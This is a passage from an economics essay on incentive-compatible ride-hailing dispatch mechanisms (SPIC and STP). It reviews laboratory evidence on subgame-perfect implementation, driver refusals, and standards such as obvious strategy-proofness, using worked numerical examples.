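By the general theorem, a mechanism that had only good equilibria may gain bad ones, but SPIC does not require every equilibrium to be good. STP's dispatches also do not depend on one agent exposing another's lie. Aghion and colleagues note that a strict equilibrium, in which any player who changes strategy does worse, survives sufficiently small doubts. In the two-district example, driver 1 earns 5 by following her dispatch and 4 by going to A. If the rider in B fails to turn up with probability p, driver 1 expects 5(1 − p) from following, so she still prefers to follow as long as p is below 20%.

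But many STP dispatches have no such margin. In the Super Bowl example, driver 3 earned 50 whether or not she took her first rider to the stadium, so the slightest doubt about that trip could determine whether she took it.

A deeper problem arises when a driver unexpectedly refuses a dispatch. In Ma and colleagues' model, it is common knowledge among drivers that the platform's information is correct, so the other drivers learn nothing about demand from a refusal. Suppose instead that they think there is a 1% chance that the platform has overlooked a concert that is about to end. A driver near the venue would notice the concert and refuse to leave. If there is no concert, she refuses by mistake 0.5% of the time. After seeing her refuse, the other drivers should put the chance of a concert at 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.005), or about 67%. They may well decide to wait too, although the platform's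 new prices don't account for a concert.

This weakens SPIC in the situations where it is supposed to improve on Nash equilibrium. A possibility with a 1% chance hardly matters while everyone follows the equilibrium, but after someone refuses to, it can become the most likely explanation for the refusal.

### What people do in the laboratory

In *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2018) tested a mechanism like Moore and Repullo's with real buyers and sellers. Both sides knew the good's value exactly in some sessions and were slightly unsure of it in others. The mechanism failed to produce truthful reports in a substantial number of cases even when both sides knew the value exactly, so small doubts about it can't fully explain the failures.

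In *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021) found that another cause is retaliation, which the large fines provoke even when the other side had good reason to make the challenge.

In the three-stage example, a buyer can retaliate against the seller at little cost to himself. If he is caught lying about a good worth 14, he gets 8 by buying it and 7 by declining. Declining leaves the seller with 7 − 9 = −2 instead of 15, so he gives up 1 to reduce her payoff by 17.

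A seller who fears this may let the lie pass. If she thinks the buyer will retaliate with probability r, challenging brings her 15 − 17r on average, which is more than 10 only if r is below about 29%. A lie gains the buyer 4 if it goes unchallenged and costs him 1 if the seller challenges it, so lying pays on average when sellers challenge fewer than four lies in five. Moderate spite, or even the fear of it, is therefore enough to make the mechanism fail.

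Fehr and colleagues found that they could explain this behavior by adding reciprocity to the theory, meaning that people reward kindness and punish unkindness. They used the revised theory to design a new mechanism, which achieved high rates of truth-telling and high efficiency.

Yi-Chun Chen and co-authors published a different repair in 2023. The buyer and seller report the value simultaneously, and a second stage follows only if their reports differ. The seller can no longer defer to the buyer's report, because she has not seen it when she makes her own. Their mechanism performed well in experiments, both with and without small doubts about the value.

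These repairs suggest that the trouble lies partly in particular designs, not only in people's ability to reason backwards. The STP mechanism avoids one of the worst features, since no driver can have another fined. But its low prices may also cause resentment. In the earlier example with three locations, driver 1 carried two riders whose trips were worth 6 in total, and earned nothing. If she goes home instead while driver 2 sets off for A, welfare falls from 7 to 1, and she loses nothing. In experiments where one person proposes how to split a sum and the other can only accept or leave both with nothing, people often turn down small shares. A driver who earns nothing from a full evening's work may react the same way.

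Experiments on the centipede game are often cited as evidence against subgame-perfect equilibrium in general. In this game, two players alternate turns. On each turn, a player either takes the larger of two piles of money, which ends the game, or passes, which doubles both piles. In the only subgame-perfect outcome, the first player takes the larger pile immediately. In experiments published in 1992, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey found that this happened in only 37 of 662 games.

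This result is weaker evidence about dispatches than it might seem, because players who pass may understand the game and expect their opponents to pass too, which would make both of them richer. In 2011 Steven Levitt, John List and Sally Sadoff reported that expert chess players almost never took immediately in the centipede game, although many of them reasoned backwards correctly in a counting game where cooperation could not help. This suggests that people are reluctant to play an equilibrium when they could both gain by leaving it, rather than that they cannot reason backwards. Drivers who can raise fares by staying away are in much the same position.

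### What drivers do on the road

There is plenty of evidence that drivers refuse dispatches when it pays. Ma and colleagues describe drivers who turn off the app while moving to an area with higher prices, and others who decline trips to quiet suburbs. They also cite a 2018 study by Cook and others of a 7% gap in hourly earnings between male and female drivers. Differences in experience, strategic cancelling of trips, driving speed, and the choice of when and where to work contributed to the gap. Ma and colleagues do not say how much cancellations alone contributed.

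Drivers also respond to prices by working more. According to Ma and colleagues, Chen and Sheldon found that surge pricing increased the supply of Uber drivers when the surge was high.

This is encouraging for SPIC in one respect, because the theory assumes that drivers notice how they can earn more and act on it. But these drivers were responding to prices that often rewarded refusal, so the evidence can't show whether they would comply if refusal were no longer profitable. Some refusals probably have causes that the model leaves out, such as tiredness or a dislike of certain neighborhoods, and better fares for the next trip may not prevent them. A platform that switched to STP would also start with drivers who had learned that refusing can be profitable.

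A field trial would have to vary the prices and compare how often drivers refused. A low refusal rate would be ambiguous if it came from drivers who accepted everything out of habit. It would be more convincing if drivers who tried refusing earned less and stopped doing it.

### How much a driver has to foresee

Even a dominant strategy can be hard to recognize. In 2017 Shengwu Li proposed a stricter test, obvious strategy-proofness. A strategy is obviously dominant if, at any point where an agent might first depart from it, the worst she could get by keeping to it is at least as good as the best she could get by departing.

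A sealed-bid second-price auction fails this test. A bidder with a value of 10 may gain nothing by bidding 10, while a bid of 7 could win the object for free and gain her 10. To see that bidding 10 is still best, she has to compare the two bids against the same rival bids. The choice is easier in an auction where the price rises until only one bidder remains, because she gets 0 if she leaves at 7 and at least 0 if she plans to stay until 10.

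Li's experiments suggest that this difference matters. Groups of four people divided four money prizes, with a random order of priority. When they submitted ranked lists of the prizes, 36% of games ended differently than they would have under honest rankings. When they picked prizes one after another, which makes the best choice obvious, only 7% did.

The STP mechanism can't pass Li's test, because following is not a dominant strategy. Under the fixed plan, driver 1 in the two-district example earns 5 in B and nothing in A whatever driver 2 does, so following is obviously best. The fixed plan is both simple and fragile because the platform does not react to anybody's mistakes.

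Li's test still assumes that an agent can confidently plan all her own later moves. In 2023, Marek Pycia and Peter Troyan introduced a finer scale of standards based on how far ahead she can plan. Under the strictest standard, she need not plan any later move, as when a shop offers her an item at a fixed price. A rising auction requires her to look one step ahead, since at each price she only has to plan to leave at the next one. Every standard on the scale requires the recommended action to be best whatever the others do, so the STP mechanism fails even the most lenient one.

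Some drivers also have to look ahead. In the Super Bowl plan, driver 3's first trip costs her 10 and pays nothing, so it is worth taking only because her next trip pays 75.

To check for herself that following her dispatches is best under STP, a driver would have to work out what she will earn if she follows them, how the platform will replan if she refuses, and what the new plan will pay her. The last two require information about every driver and rider in the city, which only the platform has. But because of the single-deviation principle, the platform could show her a short list of what she can expect to earn from each immediate choice. At 9:50, driver 3's app could show 50 for following her dispatches and −20 for staying at B. If similar lists were accurate at every later point, she would never need to consider plans in which she deviates more than once.

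She would still have to trust the figures. Over time she can compare her actual earnings with the forecast for following, but she can check the forecast for refusing only by refusing. The platform would benefit from making refusing look worse than it is.

The forecasts also assume that every other driver follows their dispatches. The platform could help a driver judge that assumption by publishing how often drivers accept. In the two-district example, driver 1 would do better to stay in B if the acceptance rate were 95%, but to go to A if it were 70%.
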